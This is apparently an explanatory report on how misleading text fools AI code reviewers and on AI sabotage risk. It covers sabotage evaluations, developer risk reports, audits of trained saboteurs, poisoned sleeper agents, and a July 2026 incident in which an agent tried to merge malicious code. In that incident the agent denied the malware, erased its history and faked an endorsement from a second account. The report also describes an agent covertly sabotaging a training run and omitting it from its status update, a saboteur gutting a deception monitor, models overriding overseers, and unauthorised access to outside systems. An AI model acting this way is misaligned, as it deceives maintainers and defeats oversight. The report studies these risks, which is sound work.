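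Using such context may be rational, since a failed scan is a sensible reason to look harder. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a closer look at harmless code would find nothing, so false alarms shouldn't rise. That rules out closer inspection as the explanation for the rise, but a reviewer that can't tell good code from bad might still reasonably rely on outside information. This is risky because the author of a change may have supplied that information. When a description makes a model less willing to flag code, false alarms also fall, so a team might think its tool had become less noisy.

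Shahriar and colleagues also showed that context written deliberately to mislead can suppress most of a model's detections.

### False assurances and false alarms

Unlike an author's reputation, a description often contains specific claims about the code, such as that a function checks its input. In October 2026, Liu and Gao tested claims of this kind in *Trusting the Tool*, using ones that a model could confirm or refute by reading the function it was given.

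The researchers wrote a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, and had it produce notes on risky operations. A note might record that a number stays within bounds before the program uses it to access memory. The experiment covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions, eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies, and 16,572 audits. In each audit, a model read one function and judged it vulnerable or safe.

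The same function could appear with no notes, true notes or false notes. A false assurance stated that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked, sometimes citing a line with no check. A false alarm stated that a check in a repaired function was missing or ineffective. The main comparison was between true and false notes about the same operations, so both directed the model to the same part of the code and only their truth differed.

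True notes helped very little. In the two configurations that received every true note, accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The harm from false assurances was larger. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each lost 19 points, the largest drops in the study.

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. The model deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions when the notes contained false alarms, compared with 67% when the notes were true. It typically looked at the operation named in the alarm, found the supposedly missing check and dismissed the warning. When given a false assurance, it more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, according to a keyword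 search that undercounts disputes of both kinds.

Part of this difference could arise because false assurances are harder to refute. A model can refute an alarm by finding one check that exists, but to refute an assurance it has to establish that no such check exists. Liu and Gao therefore asked deepseek-chat to verify every claim individually. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually recognise a false assurance when asked to verify it. Difficulty still played some part, as the model refuted every false assurance in 36 of 57 pairs of functions and every false alarm in 48.

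In four configurations, Liu and Gao noticed that false assurances moved verdicts more than false alarms did. They then wrote down a prediction that this pattern would recur and tested it on seven new models. On average, notes with false assurances shifted verdicts towards their claims by 16 points more than notes with false alarms did (95% confidence interval 10 to 24 points). Six of the seven models showed the pattern. The exception, Kimi K2.6, labelled most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes.

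### What this means for 100 vulnerable functions

The table below gives the results as counts out of 100. Liu and Gao used one set of functions for the main study and another for the final test of a remedy. The second set was harder for deepseek-chat, so the first two rows aren't directly comparable with the last two.

| Set of functions | What deepseek-chat received | Flaws found | Flaws missed |
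|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | True notes | 75 | 25 |
| Main study | False assurances | 64 | 36 |
| Final test | False assurances | 54 | 46 |
| Final test | False assurances, with each claim checked separately | 66 | 34 |

In the main study, replacing true notes with false assurances lets 11 more flaws through, a 44% increase in misses. With GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, it would let 19 more through. But even deepseek-chat finds 64 of the 100 flaws when given false assurances, so false notes often fail to get flaws past the reviewer.

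The result is less precise than these counts make it look. The comparison for deepseek-chat used 83 real functions, of which the model lost ten and gained one. On the final test set it lost only 6 points, which could have been chance. Another model, qwen-plus, lost almost nothing in the main study but 11 points in the final test. When Liu and Gao combined all the sets they had run each model on, both models had lost about 8 points. They had not planned this calculation in advance, but it uses more functions and is probably the better estimate for these two models.

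### Checking each claim separately

As one remedy, Liu and Gao instructed the model to treat each note as unverified and to quote the relevant code before relying on it. Detection under false assurances rose by 11 points, but the increase was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several remedies.

Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first test, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, a rise that could be due to chance. The first result exaggerated the benefit because the researchers had used the same functions to pick this method as the best of four.

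Other changes to the prompt did no better. Liu and Gao printed the cited line of code beside each note to make the contradiction visible, but saw no benefit. Removing all assurances didn't help against false ones either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

Splitting the review into two steps was more effective. First, a separate call to the model receives the function and a list of claims, marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the deciding lines of code. The model then looks for vulnerabilities using the remaining notes and a list of the refuted claims. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering it when the notes were true.

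The same procedure raised qwen-plus's detection rate from 78% to 84%, but the gain could be due to chance. When the notes were true, its detection rate fell by 5 points, which could also be due to chance. The evidence for separate checks is therefore good for the other model but inconclusive for qwen-plus.

Deepseek-chat's 12-point gain was larger than the 6 points it had lost to false assurances on the same set. This may be because a refuted assurance shows the model where a claimed check is missing, which in this experiment was close to the real flaw. In an earlier trial, hiding the refuted claims helped only about half as much as displaying them, which fits this explanation.

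A real change description would be harder to check in this way. Some of its claims, such as "all tests pass", can't be confirmed from the code. More importantly, separate verification doesn't help when a description understates the scope of a change, because the checker has no claim to refute about the omitted parts. The verification is also only another model's reading of the code, not a formal proof, and in the main study the checker marked about a quarter of the false assurances as confirmed or unclear.

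### A study that found no effect

*Can Adversarial Code Comments Fool AI Security Reviewers* (Thornton, February 2026) reported a more reassuring result. The study used 100 code samples in Python, JavaScript and Java, typically 15 to 60 lines long, each with one known flaw. In the main comparison, eight models reviewed the samples once without comments and once with comments that falsely presented the flaw as harmless.

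When the code had no comments, the five commercial models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, found between 89% and 96% of the flaws. Misleading comments changed their detection rates by at most about 4 points in either direction. The three open models found only 53% to 72% without comments, and their rates changed by at most 5 points. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. Across the commercial models, Thornton's figures show 14 cases in which a model missed a flaw only when the misleading comments were present and 13 in which it found a flaw only then, so the losses and gains almost cancelled out.

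Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict with Liu and Gao. Thornton wrote short samples with flaws that conventional scanners could also detect. Liu and Gao took functions from real projects, and without notes deepseek-chat found only 45% of the flaws in their main study. Misleading text is less likely to change a verdict when the flaw is obvious. But Thornton's weakest model missed nearly half the flaws and the comments still didn't make it worse, so difficulty can't fully explain the conflict.

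The two studies also measured the harm against different baselines. Thornton compared misleading comments with no comments, while Liu and Gao compared false notes with true ones. For deepseek-chat, relevant true notes had raised detection by about 6 points compared with no notes, so an 11-point drop from that level leaves it only about 5 points below its rate with no notes. This figure is rough because the sets of functions differ slightly. A loss of 5 points would be hard to confirm in Thornton's test, since even five new misses and no new finds would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance.

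The source of the text may also matter. Liu and Gao's notes supposedly came from a tool whose analysis the prompt described as exact for the function's own code. Thornton's comments came from whoever wrote the code. A model might reasonably trust the tool more. A change description resembles both, because an author writes it but may use it to report the results of tests and scans.

Both studies tested a model named deepseek-chat, with opposite results. Its detection rate rose from 89% to 93% with Thornton's misleading comments and fell from 75% to 64% with Liu and Gao's false assurances. The studies may have tested different versions, however, because the papers appeared eight months apart and a vendor can release a new version under the same name.

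Thornton's scoring could also understate the harm done by misleading comments. It counted a flaw as found if the answer contained a suitable keyword, so a model that repeated a comment's denial of the flaw might get credit for finding it. Thornton checked 14 answers about code with the more elaborate comments and found one such case. That suggests the problem was rare, but 14 answers are too few to be sure.

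The most direct evidence comes from *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026), which varied only the pull request description and found that AI reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same change. The strongest models were least affected. Together with Thornton's result, this suggests that stronger models resist misleading text better, but not completely. A similar experiment on human reviewers is still missing.

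Thornton also tested remedies. With an instruction to distrust comments, new misses fell from 14 to 4, but much of this improvement may be random variation, because 13 new finds had offset the original 14 misses. The benefit of Liu and Gao's promising instruction also shrank when they tried it again. Removing every comment lowered DeepSeek's detection rate from 93% to 89%, perhaps because honest comments contain useful information.

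Thornton's most effective remedy was to have the models verify warnings from a conventional scanner. Detection reached 96.9%, and the models found 27 of the 57 flaws they had previously missed. As in Liu and Gao's study, a warning gave the model a specific place to look. But Thornton had first confirmed that scanners could detect every flaw in the set, which favours this method. A scanner would not help with a flaw it couldn't recognise. Thornton also did not measure false alarms.

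### AI reviewers in use

Companies that run AI reviewers report good results, though mostly on questions other than misleading descriptions. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog, reports that the company receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. Its AI reviewer, BewAIre, classifies each change as benign or malicious in two stages and gives reasons. Security staff then investigate the changes classified as malicious.

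On 27 February 2026, an account that presented itself as an AI agent opened a malicious pull request in one of Datadog's public repositories. BewAIre raised an alert 33 seconds later, but by then a vulnerable automated workflow had already tried and failed to run the attacker's command. The attacker opened a second pull request 18 minutes after the first and used it to add a harmless commit to a separate branch. Datadog's rules prevented any change to the main branch, and its staff concluded that no critical secrets had been at risk.

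By the company's account, the reviewer was right both times but could not prevent the second attack. It classified proposed changes, but the attacker exploited a workflow that ran before anyone decided whether to merge. Permissions and branch rules limited the damage. The malicious content was easy to spot in the diff, so the incident is weak evidence of how BewAIre would handle a subtle flaw with a convincing description.

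Datadog had earlier reported that the tool detected every malicious commit in the company's own dataset that was linked to known compromises of npm (JavaScript) packages. Such a test can include only already discovered attacks. Datadog also offers this kind of review to customers as a preview product, according to its *Malicious PR protection* page, so it has a commercial interest in the results. *From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes an extension of the tool to whole packages. That could matter in a case like xz-utils, where the script that activated the backdoor was in the release package but not in the repository.

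Trębacz (2025), in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that OpenAI also has a model that reviews every internal pull request, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The model gave clearly better results with access to the whole repository than with the diff alone.

Positive reactions show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many flaws the reviewer missed, because developers can only react to comments that were posted. The talk warns that developers may rely too much on the reviewer and that models may learn to game its checks.

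An outside test can count the problems AI reviewers miss if it starts from problems that people have already confirmed. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) does this for pull requests that change the instruction files for coding agents. Two people checked each concern raised by human reviewers against the pull request author's later edits, the discussion and the code. Two judges then decided whether Codex, OpenCode or Claude Code had raised the same concern, and had to quote the matching passage from the AI review. This is a stricter standard than counting approving reactions, but it still can't count an AI reviewer's miss if the human reviewers missed the problem too.

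OpenAI's reviewer, like Anthropic's, comes from the same model family as the agent whose code it checks, so the reviewer and the agent could be misaligned in the same way. The experiments on context test whether someone else's text can mislead a reviewer that otherwise does its job, so they don't cover this possibility.

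## Sabotage evaluations and developers' risk reports

Developers test models for sabotage to find out whether a model might itself work against a project. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, rated the risk of a catastrophe through the model's misaligned actions as "very low but not negligible". In August, the company rated the risk from its newer models one step higher, as "low", after learning that Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests.

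### Capability and propensity

Some sabotage evaluations measure whether a model can do covert damage (capability). Testers instruct the model to cause harm without attracting attention and count how often it succeeds. Others measure whether the model does such damage unprompted (propensity). Testers assign it ordinary work that offers an opportunity or a motive for sabotage, without telling it to cause harm, and observe what it does. In the leap-year example, testers measuring capability would tell the agent to fix the day count and slip a second change past the reviewer, while testers measuring propensity would ask only for the fix.

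The distinction between propensity and capability matters most when an outsider has taken control of an agent. The outsider supplies the intent, so the model's good results in propensity tests do little to reassure a maintainer. The relevant measure is how well the model can hide things when told to.

Anthropic's first large set of such tests, *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (October 2024), mostly measured capability. In one of the four tests, models had to insert subtle bugs into a codebase without their overseers noticing. The others involved steering people towards bad decisions, hiding abilities from testers and weakening a monitoring system. Anthropic concluded that light precautions were enough for its Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet models, but that developers would probably need stronger ones soon.

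For Opus 4.6, the main capability test was SHADE-Arena, which gives a model a visible main task and a secret side task. The model succeeded in 18% of runs when it could reason in text that a monitor read, and in 16% without such reasoning. Anthropic concluded from this that a model with similar skill and a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". That holds for a model that keeps trying, because at an 18% success rate three attempts in a row would all succeed less than 1% of the time. But a single attempt would succeed almost one time in five.

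The 18% was also higher than the figures for other recent models, which Anthropic called concerning. Anthropic did not measure how skilled programmers would score on the test. It had adjusted the prompts but had not trained the model for the task, and it acknowledged that the model might have done better under other conditions. Anthropic also tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but had no confidence in the results because its prompts had clearly failed to bring out what the model could do.

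Both problems reappear in later work. For Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, Anthropic ran separate tests of selective attacks and of intentionally rare actions. The 18% figure is therefore a poor guide to the models that write most of the company's code today.

The February report is more reassuring about propensity. Simulated scenarios, examination of the model's internals and monitoring of early use produced no evidence that Opus 4.6 consistently pursued dangerous goals. They did show that, on difficult tasks, the model sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed or returned something unexpected. This dishonesty is less serious, but the same kind could easily end up in a description of a code change.

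### A status report that left out the sabotage

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a propensity test that produced an unusually clear example of a misleading description used as cover. Models played the main research agent on a project at a fictional AI company. In the scenario, the agent had twice objected to a planned training run, and the project lead had overruled it.

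In the main case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an input so that the run would finish normally without making the change the team had approved. Before writing its status update, the model considered mentioning this and decided against it. The update accurately reported a completed run with no operational errors but, like Jia Tan's commit message about new test files, left out the most important fact.

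Gemini's general status report omitted what it had done, but Gemini admitted it when the project lead asked specifically whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary had missed any local changes. This was one simulated conversation, though, and an agent with a stronger reason to lie could have lied again.

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the work covertly in 11 runs and openly overrode the team in another 8. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change, an unauthorised backup. The other ten models made no covert changes in 200 runs, but most of them often blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team. Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs.

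Opus 4.6 could therefore hide a side task fairly often when told to, yet here it reported its interference every time. Overriding openly is still a failure, but a reviewer who reads the agent's report learns about it. However, zero covert cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

These rates can't be used to rank the models either, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures and had refined this one mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another scenario might have produced failures in a different model. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. There were too few runs to tell whether this suspicion affected how often it sabotaged the work.

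### The code-backdoor pathway

Anthropic's February report describes eight pathways by which sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe, including code backdoors. In this scenario, Opus 4.6 plants weaknesses in Anthropic's own systems that people are unlikely to notice but later models can easily find and use to compromise the company. If an engineer did notice suspicious code, the model could offer a harmless explanation, which Anthropic lists as a secondary contributing factor. A change description can provide such an explanation earlier, before the engineer becomes suspicious.

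Anthropic rates the pathway as low in frequency and high in complexity, meaning that a few actions might be enough but would be hard to get right. A backdoor would have to add a great deal to the code's existing weaknesses and be much easier for a later model to find than for a person. Anthropic expects this to take considerable strategic thinking, many attempts or both.

It names three mitigating factors and rates each of them as moderate:

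- **Lack of propensity.** Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have consistent goals that would lead to many attempts. It could still misbehave in unusual contexts, but Anthropic doubts that it would then act with enough skill and subtlety, and saw nothing of the kind when it tested the model with tempting opportunities in high-stakes code.
- **Monitoring.** Staff watch the model as they work with it, an automatic monitor later checks a sample of sessions, and code goes through review before it enters the shared codebases. Security-relevant code gets more consistent review than early research code.
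- **Ordinary security infrastructure.** Limits and monitors on network traffic could stop or expose a backdoor regardless of who wrote it.

A misleading description cannot influence network controls, and an unexpected network connection exposed the tj-actions attack. The other two factors, monitoring and evidence on propensity, depend more on judgement. A harmless-sounding explanation could mislead the staff and reviewers who do the monitoring, and the evidence on propensity comes from tests that the model might recognise as tests.

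Anthropic argues that it would probably be enough to catch a fairly low percentage of attempts, because a few clear cases would prompt a search for the rest. Suppose the safeguards catch each attempt with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of catching at least one of n attempts is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of attempts | If safeguards catch 5% of attempts | If they catch 10% | If they catch 30% |
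|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 8 | 34% | 57% | 94% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | over 99% |
| 50 | 92% | 99% | over 99% |

The argument works well for a model that attempts sabotage dozens of times, but badly for one that tries once. Jia Tan needed only eight malicious commits, and if each had a 10% chance of being caught, all eight would escape notice about 43% of the time. Attempts by the same model are also unlikely to be independent, because a cover story that satisfies one reviewer may well satisfy the next. That would make the true chances of detection lower than in the table.

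Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which column applies, and Anthropic itself had limited evidence. It had tested parts of its automatic monitoring, but not the whole process from a model's bad action to someone noticing it. The automatic monitor covered at least 10% of prompts from most users of Claude Code, but other internal uses had no automatic monitoring. Anthropic had made only a modest effort to find out how reliably its staff reported bad behaviour.

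The gap remained two months later. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and corrected it on 10 April to clarify that its adversarial testing had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

In February, a person had to review all code before it entered Anthropic's shared codebases, and Claude's automatic review could not block a merge. The Claude Code team's newer process merges some changes without human approval, so the February assessment doesn't automatically apply to it.

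All these safeguards protect Anthropic's own code. For outside users, the company had no monitoring aimed at sabotage and relied on people to report problems. The maintainer of a small library who receives a pull request from Claude may benefit from the model's good behaviour, but not from Anthropic's internal monitoring.

### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has been the main outside reviewer of these reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as very low but not fully negligible. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not have made obvious. METR thought this unlikely, given experience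 with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

The objection is relevant to code because a short omission takes little planning. An agent might need to reason visibly to design an elaborate backdoor, but it could leave one line out of a pull request description without doing so.

For Opus 4.6, METR saw an unredacted version of the report and other internal material. It again agreed with the overall rating but considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, so it suspected they had missed more. It recommended deeper work on test recognition and disguised reasoning.

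METR also said it agreed partly because, by the time of its review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Without this evidence from outside the report, METR would have been less confident.

In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a cybersecurity evaluation in January, before the risk report came out. This doesn't contradict what METR wrote, which was about public use. But it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed in a developer's own logs for seven months, which makes the absence of known incidents less reassuring.

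METR's access has varied too. For the August report, its reviewers worked only from the internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

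### Why the rating rose to "low"

The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger internal model called Model 2. It keeps code backdoors on its list of pathways but builds the argument differently. For each kind of misalignment, it breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

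thezvi accepts this as bookkeeping but doubts that anyone can measure the factors. Anthropic fills them in with verbal ratings, most of which depend on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a model can't hide its misbehaviour, then a clean record means something. If it can, the record means much less, and Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would then fail. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

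In thezvi's reading, the claims together would have supported a "very low" rating for the kinds of misalignment they cover, but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution. In the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company had disclosed three of them on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, including the fourth incident, which occurred in January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked as if they might involve internet access. It found the same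 four incidents and no others as severe.

The four incidents weakened a premise of the whole argument, that Anthropic would notice if something went badly wrong. thezvi asks how the company can be sure it would notice when it had missed these break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old logs. None of the four was a code backdoor, so the higher rating is not evidence that Claude has planted any.

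The second search was far more thorough, which is somewhat reassuring. But the same kind of search would probably miss a backdoor that the model has described as routine cleanup, because the backdoor has no marker that a program can look for, such as the web address left by an unauthorised internet connection.

### Auditing models trained to sabotage

Anthropic has also tested whether its auditors would recognise a model that sabotages work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. They then ran a lighter form of the company's usual audit on all five.

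Some of the sabotage came with a false description. In one training example, the model deleted test files when it was supposed to be fixing style errors, and labelled the command as cleaning up a test directory. During the audit, one saboteur was urgently asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. It removed the patterns the monitor used to detect deception, then reported that the service was fixed and that it had simplified the detector to save memory. The change might well have stopped the crashes, and a busy engineer could have accepted the report.

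An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, the human auditor in Anthropic's real audits, did the same job here and had two hours to study the results without knowing which model was which. He correctly identified all five models, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always described the bad behaviour correctly, but the evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them into a summary and average scores. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts that scored highest for troubling behaviour.

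The harmless models made the saboteurs harder to detect because they also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the comparison models had behaved as well as the released ones. One of the harmless models, while acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false report of what it had seen. This is a concern for any arrangement in which Claude reviews Claude, since a reviewer can mislead without being a saboteur.

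During the audit, Bowman also missed a kind of test that led a saboteur to state that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

The audit was easier than a real one in an important respect, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their behaviour from auditors. All three sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. They also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. A model that made only small, deniable errors, like those the Underhanded C Contest rewarded, would be much harder to catch.

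The earlier exercises summarised in the February report had mixed results. An automated audit identified the odd behaviour in 7 of 10 deliberately altered models without human help. One of the three misses was a model that secretly held back effort on research, which looks much like ordinary incompetence. The researchers worked hard to hide the bad trait in only one of the major exercises, and that one used Claude Haiku 3.5, a far weaker model than today's.

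### Poisoned coding agents

An audit by the developer can't detect tampering that happens after the audit. Many organisations take a model that somebody else has released, train it further on data from the internet and use the result as a coding agent. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft's security researchers, found that an outsider can hijack such an agent through its supply chain, by poisoning the training data or a copy of the model, and then run code on the victim's machine.

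A separate Microsoft study published two days earlier, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), reports that a very small edit to a finished model can turn a capable agent into a "sleeper agent", which works normally until something triggers it. It also reports that advanced AI agents can detect the tampering by looking for anomalies in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

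TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* mainly recommends inspecting a model's weights as carefully as software. This is difficult because weights, unlike a diff that a person can read, are long lists of numbers that look meaningless, like the compressed test files that hid the xz-utils backdoor. An organisation that follows the advice will need tools to read the weights, and will have to trust those tools.

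Until something triggers it, a sleeper agent can write good code with accurate descriptions, as Jia Tan did for two years. Ordinary review during that period would only increase reviewers' trust in it. Anthropic concedes in its February report that such narrowly targeted behaviour would be especially hard to catch in its own audits. It adds that a skilled attacker could include detailed instructions in the poisoned data, which might make the agent better at avoiding safeguards than a model that became misaligned by accident.

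### When a model suspects a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would at work. Anthropic says the possibility that it doesn't is the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments. To make the tests more realistic, the company gave Opus 4.6 the same instructions and tools that Claude Code uses, based scenarios on real internal work and discarded unconvincing ones. It also repeated most of its important tests while suppressing the internal activity that seemed to represent the idea of being tested.

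These measures reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Recognising a test makes little difference to the results if the model is harmless, but a model with harmful aims has a strong incentive to behave well when it recognises one, so the results are least reliable for the models the tests are meant to detect. thezvi makes a similar objection to the August report, which treats test recognition as only a partial threat to its conclusions.

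A model can also behave worse when it mistakes a real situation for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration error, the systems it attacked were real. Some alarming behaviour in staged tests may likewise occur because the model believes nothing is at stake. The rate in real use could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in tests.

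Anthropic also makes an argument that does not depend on fooling the model. It argues that complicated sabotage takes step-by-step planning, that Opus 4.6 can do little of this planning without writing it down, and that a monitor can read what it writes. In December 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the reasoning of frontier models is becoming harder to monitor. The argument was already weaker for simple acts of sabotage, as METR's objection about instinctual reasoning implies.

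The volume of code changes creates another difficulty. Suppose an agent hides something harmful in one of every 10,000 changes. An audit of 2,100 transcripts would have about an 81% chance of finding no example, assuming each transcript is as likely as a real change to reveal the behaviour. If the same agent wrote all of the roughly 30,000 changes that enter Anthropic's main repository each day, about three of them would be harmful.

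But the other safeguards would probably soon expose a saboteur that active. Even if they caught only one harmful change in ten, the chance of exposing it within a week would be almost 90%. Tests before release and monitoring afterwards therefore make up for each other's gaps reasonably well when the misbehaviour is frequent or careless. They protect much less against an agent that waits for one good opportunity. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could do this, but that was the one test whose results it could not trust.

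There are few real cases to check the tests against, although an AI agent did try to get malicious code merged in July 2026. For now, staged tests provide stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. When Gemini leaves its own sabotage out of a status report, the test proves that a current model can behave this way without an instruction to deceive. If another model completes the same scenario honestly, a maintainer still has to check its next pull request, because the model may behave differently outside that scenario.

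## The July 2026 attempt by an AI agent to get malicious code merged

In late July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent about 34 hours trying to get malicious code merged into a real open-source project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given the agent a hacking exercise, and the agent wrongly concluded that the project was part of it. The agent presented its change as a bug fix and endorsed its own work from a second account. When someone publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Unlike the staged sabotage tests, this attempt affected people outside the exercise.

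### The exercise

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents were working on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into to find a hidden piece of data called the flag. AISI ran seven models on the ranges, 122 times in all, to compare an existing range with a new one.

AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally stop people from using the models for hacking. Both choices were standard in its cyber tests, which are meant to measure the most a model can do. The agents already had internet access, so none tried to break out of the test environment.

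AISI stresses that the public cannot use the models in this form. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited customers for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5. The test conditions may therefore be less unusual for those customers than they sound.

### A real bug fix as cover

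The agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the name of one repository matched a keyword from the exercise's theme. That led the agent to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in the range's network records. Both matches were coincidences, but the agent decided to compromise the second developer's software, expecting an automatic update to carry the malicious code onto a machine inside the range.

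The agent opened a pull request that fixed a real bug but also contained hidden malicious code. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows the pull request's title as "Fix crash by adding fallback". The agent added that it had reviewed the change itself and believed it was ready to merge. As with some of the commit messages in the xz-utils attack, the title was accurate but did not mention the malicious code.

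A bystander then warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The agent replied, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." This was false, and a reader could check it against the diff. The agent also rewrote its branch's history to remove the evidence.

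At one point the agent claimed that the malicious code had been left in by accident after private testing. An honest developer might say the same, so the excuse gave the agent the kind of deniability that the Underhanded C Contest rewarded. But the agent went through three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after somebody caught it. Anyone who saw the whole sequence would find an accident hard to believe, which is presumably why the agent altered the record.

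### An endorsement from an invented user

The agent used a second account to pose as a user of the software. From that account, it wrote that it had reviewed the code and saw no malware in the diff, and it used the first account to reply with thanks for "the independent verification". Willison also reproduced a summary of the model's reasoning, which shows that the agent planned to wait a few minutes between its denial and the endorsement so that the two would not look coordinated.

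A reviewer who distrusts an author's description may look for a second opinion, but here the same agent supplied both the description and the endorsement. The endorsement was also specific, referring to the diff and denying what Demir had reported.

Demir told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with AI agents. After reading the replies from both accounts, he began to doubt his conclusion, although it was correct. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. This is one person's recollection and can't replace the missing experiment on how false descriptions affect human reviewers, but it suggests that confident denials can make someone doubt a problem they have already found.

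Running the code settled the question because neither account could influence the result, but it was also risky. According to the diagram, the agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment during the test, so Demir would have been worse off if he had used his ordinary computer.

The agent emailed both developers under invented names, and it also wrote false messages meant for other AI systems. Posing as a bot, it claimed that the pull request had been approved and was waiting to be merged. Demir also found instructions for AI coding tools that the agent had hidden in a bug report on another of the developer's projects. AI reviewers often accept false assurances in experiments, so a project that let an agent act on such messages might have been easier to fool.

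The project's human maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons. Demir had already raised the alarm by then, so nobody can tell whether the maintainer would have found the hidden code unaided. AISI acknowledges that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant.

Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* cites AISI's finding that merging the earlier versions could have compromised developers or users. The last version relied on an address inside the range, so it would not have worked anywhere else.

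On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff soon found the pull request, and within an hour they had stopped every run. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time, and it accepts that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

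### Why 17 against 2 is not a comparison

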